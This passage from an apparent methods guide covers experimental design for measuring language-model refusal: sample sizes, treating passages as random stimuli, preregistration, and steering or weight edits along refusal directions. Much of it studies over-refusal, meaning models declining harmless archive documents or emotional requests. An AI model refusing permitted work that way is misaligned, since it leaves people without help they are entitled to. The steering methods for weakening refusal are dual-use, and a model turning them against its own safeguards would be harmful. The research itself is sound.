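Running each document once takes fewer replies in total than running it ten times (245 per arm instead of 690), so it is the better choice if suitable documents are plentiful. In this experiment, someone has to read every document to check that it is harmless and that a paragraph can go in the middle, so ten runs are attractive because they reduce the number of documents from 245 to 69. More than ten runs would help little, because the effect varies between documents and even unlimited runs would require 49 of them.

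The calculation assumes that the documents are a random sample, that runs are independent, and that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. It is also conservative, because it calculates the noise as if every document had the average refusal rate. If the model tends to refuse the same documents often in both arms, 196 documents would be enough with one run and 64 with ten.

The assumed standard deviation is a guess, but it can be checked against existing data. The confidence intervals in Zhang and colleagues' test of 130 prompts on eight models imply that effects varied between prompts with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, including noise from ten runs per version. With the same noise included, the assumed value is about 0.30, which is within that range. A small pilot with the archive's own documents would be a better guide.

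### Passages as a sample of possible texts

The calculation so far does not cover how many poisoning passages to use. Suppose that such passages make no difference on average, but that individual passages raise or lower refusal by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of 8 points. They might vary because one describes the symptoms in detail and another reads like an instruction. A researcher who puts a single passage into 87 documents, with ten runs per arm, and calculates the standard error from the documents alone will get a significant result about 47% of the time. The result may be true of her passage, but it is very weak evidence about poisoning passages in general.

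The psychologist Herbert Clark named this error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. Experimenters would test a few words or sentences on many people, calculate uncertainty from the differences between people, and draw conclusions about language in general. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that allowed for variation in only one sample, either the people or the words, sometimes gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

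Statisticians call a factor fixed if the conclusion concerns only the levels in the experiment, and random if those levels represent a larger population. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by Judd, Westfall and Kenny, shows how to treat participants and test materials as random. In a refusal experiment, the documents correspond to the participants and the passages to the materials.

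An experiment on a single fixed model supports a claim about that model, but averaging results from three models does not support a claim about language models in general. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive.

#### The variance with two samples

Let $P$ be the number of passages, and let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation of the effect between passages, measured for each target against its own comparison text. Some passages may also have an unusual effect in particular documents, with standard deviation $\sigma_{ht}$. If the $K$ runs for each document and arm are spread evenly over $m$ passages, then

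$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{ht}^2}{Nm} + \frac{s^2}{NK}.$$

This assumes that documents and passages are independent random samples and that every passage appears equally often. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives a formula of the same form for experiments in which both samples appear in every condition, and comes with an online power calculator.

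The second term doesn't get smaller as $N$ grows. With $\sigma_t = 0.08$ and four passages, it is $0.08^2/4 = 0.0016$, so the standard error can't fall below 0.04 however many documents the researcher uses, and she needs 0.036. With unlimited documents, her power would be at most about 70% if she knows $\sigma_t$, and only about 40% if she has to estimate it from the four passages.

With 24 passages the second term is 0.00027. Setting $\sigma_{ht}$ to zero for now, she needs

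$$N = \frac{0.0625 + 0.025}{0.0357^2 - 0.08^2/24} \approx 87$$

documents. The table shows the trade-off for ten runs per document in each arm.

| Passages | Documents needed |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | No number is enough |
| 6 | about 420 |
| 8 | about 185 |
| 12 | about 118 |
| 24 | about 87 |
| 48 | about 77 |

It is better to use a different passage in each of a document's ten runs than to repeat one passage. If $\sigma_{ht}$ is 0.15, repeating one passage raises the number of documents needed from 87 to 109, while using ten passages raises it only to 89. The researcher therefore pairs each of her 96 documents with ten of the 24 passages and runs each pairing once per arm, so every passage appears in 40 documents. In the original arm, she runs each document ten times unchanged. The total, including that arm, is 4,800 replies.

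The assumed standard deviation of 8 points between passages may be too low. The effects of Zhang and colleagues' ten writing-style words had a standard deviation of about 9 points on harmful prompts and 20 points on harmless ones. If the standard deviation between poisoning passages were 20 points, the researcher would need at least 32 passages, however many documents the experiment used.

The researcher also has to actually sample the passages at random. Passages she writes herself in one afternoon will share her style and her idea of a poisoning, and if she picks the most lurid paragraphs in the log, her result will apply only to lurid paragraphs. Anyone replicating the experiment later should draw new passages, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends for psychology, because reusing the old ones would also reproduce their peculiarities.

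### Running the experiment

The researcher shuffles all 4,800 requests together and sends each in a fresh session. If she ran the arms one after another, a change in the provider's filters on the second day could look like an effect of the passage. Shuffling spreads such a change over all five arms.

She also requests a dated model version instead of a name that always points to the latest one, and saves the version identifier returned with each reply. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that effects measured in one configuration may be a poor guide to another, because responses shift with the temperature, the prompt and model updates. Some updates may not change the identifier, so repeating 50 of the original requests at the beginning and end of the run gives a rough check for large changes.

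The labeller sees replies in random order without knowing which arm each came from. The researcher also asks the model, in a separate session for each version of a document, when the document was written, to check that the insertion hasn't simply confused the model.

### Calculating the interval

The confidence interval has to allow for the fact that other documents and other passages could have been in the experiment. One way to do this is a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing ones:

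1. Draw 96 documents at random from the 96, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 24 passages from the 24 in the same way, each together with its comparison texts.
3. Count each pairing once for every combination of its document and its passage. A document drawn twice and a passage drawn three times count six times.
4. Calculate the refusal rate with the target minus the rate with the same-topic text, always using both arms of the same pairing.
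5. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

This interval tends to be somewhat too wide, because drawing both documents and passages counts the noise in single replies more than once. An alternative is a mixed model, a regression that separately estimates the variation between documents and between passages. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* includes R code for one.

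With the variances assumed above, the standard error of the 20-point difference would be about 3.5 points, giving an interval from 13 to 27. Treating all 960 replies in each arm as independent would make the interval half as wide. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar problem in evaluations that use models as judges. In its safety and ideology examples, standard errors that ignored variation between judges and prompt wordings were 53% to 70% too small. Adding test items made such intervals less trustworthy, because they narrowed while the ignored variation stayed the same.

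The width of an interval also depends on what the analyst resamples. Zhang and colleagues computed all their intervals by resampling prompts, so the interval around their 37-point effect for ten harm words reflects variation across prompts but not across words.

The researcher should report the difference for each of the 24 passages, because an average can hide which ones matter. If three passages that state a dose account for most of the 20 points, the dose is the next feature to test.

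### Testing many features

You may find 40 candidate features in the archive's log instead of one. If none of them affects refusal and the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. *From Prompts to Constructs* notes that this problem is worse with language models than with human participants, because trying another variation is so easy.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The researcher orders the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on. She stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold and treats it and all the later ones as not significant. The smallest p-value must be below 0.00125, so keeping 80% power for a single real effect takes about twice as many documents and passages. Testing a few well-chosen features is often a better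 use of the same budget.

The four contrasts in the poisoning experiment may not need a correction for multiple comparisons. If the researcher will claim an effect only when the target produces more refusals than every comparison text, all the tests have to succeed, which makes a false claim less likely. If she would claim an effect when any one test was significant, she should apply Holm's method.

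### Testing combinations

The archive's staff might wonder whether telling the model that the reader is a historian would prevent the refusals. They could test this with a factorial design, in which two or more features vary independently so that every combination occurs. These rates are again invented.

| | Harmless same-topic text | Target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement about the reader | 11% | 31% | 20 points |
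| "The reader is a historian" | 10% | 19% | 9 points |

The interaction is the difference between the differences, 9 − 20 = −11 points. The statement about the historian hardly affects refusal of the harmless text but cuts the effect of the poisoning passage by more than half. An experiment that varied the statement only in documents with the harmless text would have shown almost no effect.

Floor and ceiling effects can create interactions in percentage points that disappear in odds, so calculating both is useful. In this table, the target multiplies the odds of refusal by 3.6 with the neutral statement and by 2.1 with the historian, so the interaction appears on both scales.

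Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a simple effect of the same size. If the two differences being compared are independent and equally precise, the standard error of the interaction is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either difference. A 10-point interaction therefore takes twice as many documents and passages to detect as a 10-point simple effect, and a 5-point interaction takes eight times as many.

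The number of combinations also doubles with each feature that can be present or absent, so five features give 32. Running a random sample of the combinations, as *No for Some, Yes for Others* did, is an efficient way to estimate the average effect of each feature. Anyone studying a particular combination should check that the sample includes enough draws of it.

### Writing down the plan

Preregistration means depositing a dated copy of the plan, usually in a public registry, before collecting the data. Without it, a researcher could see the results before deciding whether partial summaries count as refusals, which documents to exclude or which comparison text to emphasise. She might make each choice in good faith and still end up with the combination that favours her hypothesis.

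Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label texts. Changing the model or the prompt that produced the labels led to wrong conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses. Someone who chose these settings deliberately could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

For the archive, the registered plan would contain the decisions in the design table, the texts, the labelling rule, the sample sizes, the analysis code and a rule for handling replies that are blocks or error messages. It would also include a result that would count against the claim. For instance, if the whole confidence interval for the main contrast lies below 10 points, the researcher will conclude that any effect is too small to matter to the archive.

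The plan allows a pilot if its data stay out of the main analysis. Researchers can use the pilot to estimate $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_t$, find passages that don't fit their documents and check whether the labelling rule works. Zhang and colleagues similarly developed every procedure on Qwen3.5-4B before testing it on seven other models. The plan also allows unplanned analyses, but they go in a separate part of the report, as ideas to test on new documents and passages.

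### Judging a finished study

The same design can serve as a checklist for evaluating other people's experiments. A study with a missing arm usually still has some value, but the gap limits the conclusions its results can support.

| What is missing | Rival explanation | Strongest claim still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any experimental change to the prompts | Prompts with the feature differ in other ways | The feature predicts refusal in this collection |
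| A rerun of the original prompts, when earlier refusals decided which prompts to edit | The model would have answered some of them on a second try anyway | Some of these prompts get answers after editing |
| Every comparison text | Any added text would have the same effect | Adding this text changes refusal of these prompts |
| Coherent neutral text, when random text is present | The random text is odd enough to change refusal, or any readable prose would have the same effect | The target and random text of the same length have different refusal rates |
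| Harmless text on the same topic | The topic alone causes the refusals | The target raises refusal more than unrelated prose |
| A control rewrite, when a model edited the prompts | Incidental changes in wording | The edited prompts have a different refusal rate |
| More than one target text | A peculiarity of that text | This particular text changes refusal |
| A harmless task in every arm | The insertion confuses the model | The model declines more often, for an unknown reason |
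| A check of the labels in each arm | The labeller makes different errors in different arms | The labeller marks more replies as refusals |
| A plan that predates the results | The researcher chose the most favourable analysis | The effect is worth testing in a new experiment |

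## Interventions inside the model

Suppose the archive's experiment shows that paragraphs about poisonings raise the refusal rate by 20 points more than harmless paragraphs about arsenic. The staff then know what in the document causes the refusals, but not how the model gets from reading the paragraph to refusing. The paragraph might lead the model to represent the request as dangerous, or it might trigger a refusal without that step. To find out which, researchers have to change the model's internal calculations while it runs. They mostly do this with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

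### Adding a direction during a run

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer receives a list of activations, often several thousand numbers long, and passes on an updated list. One can picture such a list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is another list of the same length, and adding it to the activations moves the point. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list at one layer and token, $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction and $a$ sets the size of the push, the new activations are

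$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + a\,\mathbf{v}.$$

The later layers continue from $\mathbf{h}'$, and the model writes its reply as usual. The prompt and the parameters stay the same.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in a wide range of open models depends on a single direction in each model's activations, and that adding this direction makes a model refuse.

### A direction built from matched words

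Zhang and colleagues built their direction from words instead of from refused and answered requests. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of a harm word and a neutral word, and appended both words of every pair to every prompt. For prompt $p$ and pair $w$, they recorded the activations just before the reply and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{D}_{pw} = \mathbf{h}_{pw}^{\text{harm}} - \mathbf{h}_{pw}^{\text{neutral}}.$$

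Subtracting one version's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two share, including the prompt and the presence of a stray word. The difference is the content effect measured in activations, and unlike Ovcharov's subtraction of distances, it keeps the direction.

The direction is the average of the 2,304 differences. In Qwen3.5-4B, it accounted for 30% of the differences' total squared length at one of the two tokens where the researchers measured it. The rest varied with the prompt, the word pair or the combination of the two, so most of a harm word's effect on the activations lies outside the shared direction. For 21 of the 24 pairs, the average difference still pointed nearly the same way as the overall average. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effects on refusal.

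A direction can fit the prompts and words used to build it but fail on others. To check for this, the researchers divided the prompts into four groups and the word pairs into another four. They tested each group of prompts and pairs with a direction built only from the other groups. In 95% of these tests, the harm word moved the activations the expected way along the direction. Larger movements tended to occur with larger rises in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after adjusting for the average prompt and word.

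The next test added the direction to see whether the movement itself affects refusal. It used 136 prompts that had played no part in building the direction, and a push of 1.5 times the average shift. This test produced the rises of 4 to 39 points across the eight models, with the smallest in Llama-3.2-3B and the largest in Qwen3.5-2B. Half that push had a smaller effect. Because the full push is larger than the shift an average harm word produces, these figures don't measure how much of a typical word's effect passes through the direction.

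A separate test on Qwen3.5-4B used a weaker push, half the average shift, on prompts that ended in a neutral word. Refusal rose by 8.6 points, and the share of replies that gave substantive help fell by 8.2 points. The push therefore made the model less helpful as well as more likely to use the language of refusal.

### Random directions as controls

Pushing a model's activations in any direction may disturb its behavior, so the simplest control is to push them equally far in a random direction. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, random pushes changed refusal by at most 2 points.

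Equal size does not guarantee an equal disturbance, however. The later layers may respond strongly to a push in one direction and hardly at all to an equally long push in another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match directions by how much they change the model's output on unrelated prompts. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before the push, $p$, and after it, $q$:

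$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero if the push changes nothing, and about 0.02 if it changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 60% and 40%.

Like matching the length of random text, this control equalizes the side effect that the researcher wants to rule out. Zhang and colleagues had to make random directions 1.7 to 4.7 times as large before they disturbed the output on harmless prompts as much as the model's own direction did. For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of the size, so random directions of equal size had caused only about a third to a twentieth of the disturbance and were a weak control.

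The enlarged random direction still had less effect than the model's own direction in every model, though in the two largest models it produced about half as much change. The paper gives this model-by-model comparison only for pushes away from refusal, so the comparison is indirect evidence for the finding about raising refusal. The researchers used only one enlarged random direction per model, so the typical effect of such a direction is uncertain.

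#### What a random direction leaves untested

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or 0.014 when $d$ is 5,000. Random directions can therefore show that pushing in most directions doesn't have the effect, but they provide little evidence about directions related to the chosen one. A related direction would be a closer control, just as harmless text on the same topic is a closer control than random tokens.

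Luo and colleagues tried a closer control in a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They built their direction from pairs of contrasting examples, then rebuilt it 320 times, each time swapping the two members of randomly chosen pairs. Four of the rebuilt directions had as large an effect as the original, while none of 320 random directions did. All four were very similar to the original, with cosines above 0.80. The rebuilt directions are a harder test partly because many still contain much of the original, and Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how much.

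As with neutral texts, an average over random directions can hide large effects that cancel, so a study should report the spread as well.

An effect that passes these controls may still not appear in ordinary replies. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose directions for refusal and six other behaviours by having four models pick between two prepared answers. Averaged over the behaviours, the directions clearly outperformed random, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls. When the models wrote their own replies to 24 prompts, steering them towards refusal did not raise the average refusal score, which went from 2.62 to 2.51 on a scale of 0 to 4.

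### Emotional requests and a control that comes close

*EmoRSS* applies the same kind of intervention to over-refusal. The researchers put first-person emotional statements before requests without changing the task, and this increased refusals of harmless requests. They identified a refusal direction from the activations for unemotional requests. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recurring features, to find 32 features closely aligned with that direction. Together these features define what the paper calls a refusal subspace.

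The table shows how often two models refused harmless, unemotional requests after a push towards refusal, compared with random pushes.

| Push | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| Random direction | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Refusal direction | 24.0% | 8.9% |
| Random subspace | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| Refusal subspace | 32.8% | 11.7% |

On Llama, pushing along the refusal direction and pushing along the refusal subspace both did clearly better than their controls. On Qwen, the direction did no better than a random one, and the subspace did only 2.3 points better than its control. *EmoRSS* still concludes that both control refusal in both models. For the direction on Qwen, it bases this on the model's preference for the first token of its reply, which shifted more than it did with the random push.

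The researchers next tested whether reversing the emotional shift would remove the extra refusals. They estimated how far emotional statements moved the activations within the subspace, then subtracted that amount. On Llama, the emotional statements had raised refusal of harmless requests from 17.2% to 21.4%. Subtracting the shift lowered it to 18.8%, but a random push of the same size lowered it to 19.5%. On Qwen, refusal had risen from 6.3% to 22.9%, and the subtraction lowered it to 18.0%, compared with 21.1% for the random push. Each model received 128 harmless emotional requests, so the gap between the subtraction and the random push was about one request on Llama and four on Qwen.

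The main results come from much stronger pushes, 20 times the estimated shift for Llama and 10 times for Qwen. Refusal of harmless emotional requests then fell to 7.3% in both models. Llama gave a substantive answer to 112 of the 128 requests, up from 98, and Qwen to 119, up from 110. The stronger pushes reduced over-refusal, but they are weaker evidence about what emotion does inside the model, because Llama then refused far less often than it had refused the unemotional versions, so the push did more than cancel the emotional shift.

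The random controls described above also used the original strength, and a random push can have a larger effect when it is stronger. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study unrelated to refusal, a single random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 points at one high strength and 7.8 points at double that strength. A fair control for the main EmoRSS results would use the same strength as the push it is compared with.

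Experiments with strong pushes also need to test the model's other abilities. When the researchers applied the emotional shift to Llama without restricting it to the refusal features, refusal fell to 1.6%. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 58.4% to 24.1%, about what guessing among four answers would give. With the restriction, Llama scored 60.3%. Qwen's score fell from 65.0% to 61.5%.

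### Sufficient causes and unique causes

An internal change is a sufficient cause of refusal if making it produces refusals. It is a necessary cause if refusals don't occur without it. Adding a direction can show only that the change is sufficient, and refusal may have several sufficient causes.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, which audits methods for selecting which rows of a model's weights are tied to refusal. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. The methods scored rows by how much they favoured answering over refusing on harmful prompts, relative to matched harmless ones. Switching off the highest-scoring rows should therefore make the model refuse more harmful requests.

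With one scoring method, Llama 3.1 8B refused 81% of requests involving hate and 93% of those involving crime after the edit. As a control, the researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer. The refusal rates were then 27% and 26%, so the effect depends on which rows are switched off and not just on the layers. The random edit apparently lowered refusal, since the unedited model had refused about 49% of the hate requests. For those requests, switching off the chosen rows therefore raised refusal by about 33 points over the unedited model, compared with 54 points over the control.

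The edits were also less selective than the paper's summary suggests. For hate and crime, the edited model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, but on a benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous, its refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

Two of the scoring methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, both raised refusal but chose largely different rows. Of the rows that at least one method ranked in its top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in the top 1% for both. For lists of equal length, this means each shared about 6% to 11% of its rows with the other. Someone using only one method might have called its rows the model's refusal mechanism, although mostly different rows could produce the same behaviour. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that the rows are sufficient, not that they are necessary or unique.

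The same refusal can also have different internal causes. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and another that separates refused from answered ones. Adding either direction to the activations on a harmless request can cause a refusal. To distinguish their effects, the researchers appended a question to the request, such as whether it could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from "No" to an affirmative one, while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The refusal direction can therefore cause a refusal without changing the model's assessment of the request.

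Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal in activations from the end of the whole input, just before the reply. Zhang and colleagues measured at the same point, so their direction may reflect a tendency to refuse more than an assessment of harm, although neither study tested this. An archive researcher could use Zhao and colleagues' question to investigate whether a poisoning paragraph changes the model's assessment of the request or only its reply.

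A refusal rate can't distinguish between directions that raise it equally. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes earlier work that found separate directions for eleven categories of refusal. Steering the model along any of them produced refusals about equally well, and the refusals differed mainly in their phrasing.

### From the direction back to the prompt

A direction can reliably raise refusal without showing which feature of a prompt normally activates it. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* looked for features in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B that feed into the model's refusal direction. The researchers used three harmless requests that the model answered. Adding a feature for sexual content made it refuse to explain how to hug someone, adding one for infectious disease made it refuse to explain how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and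 adding one for scams made it refuse to explain how to get a client to pay for a service.

These three prompts were handpicked and are close to the border of refusal, so they don't show how common such features are, only that quite different content can lead to refusal through the same direction. If a paragraph about a poisoning moves the archive's model along that direction, the cause could be the poison, the killing, or a detail that resembles an instruction, and only changing the paragraph can show which.

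To test whether the poisoning paragraph affects refusal through the direction, the researcher needs to change both the prompt and the activations. She first checks that the poisoning paragraph moves the activations further along the direction than the harmless paragraph about arsenic does. She then subtracts that extra movement in both arms and measures refusal again. In an invented example, refusal falls from 31% to 17% with the poisoning paragraph and from 11% to 9% with the harmless one. The difference between the arms shrinks from 20 points to 8, which suggests that about 12 of the 20 points depend on the movement. As a control, an equally disruptive change in a random direction should leave most of the difference in place. The remaining 8 points may come from a different mechanism, or the direction may measure the same mechanism imperfectly.
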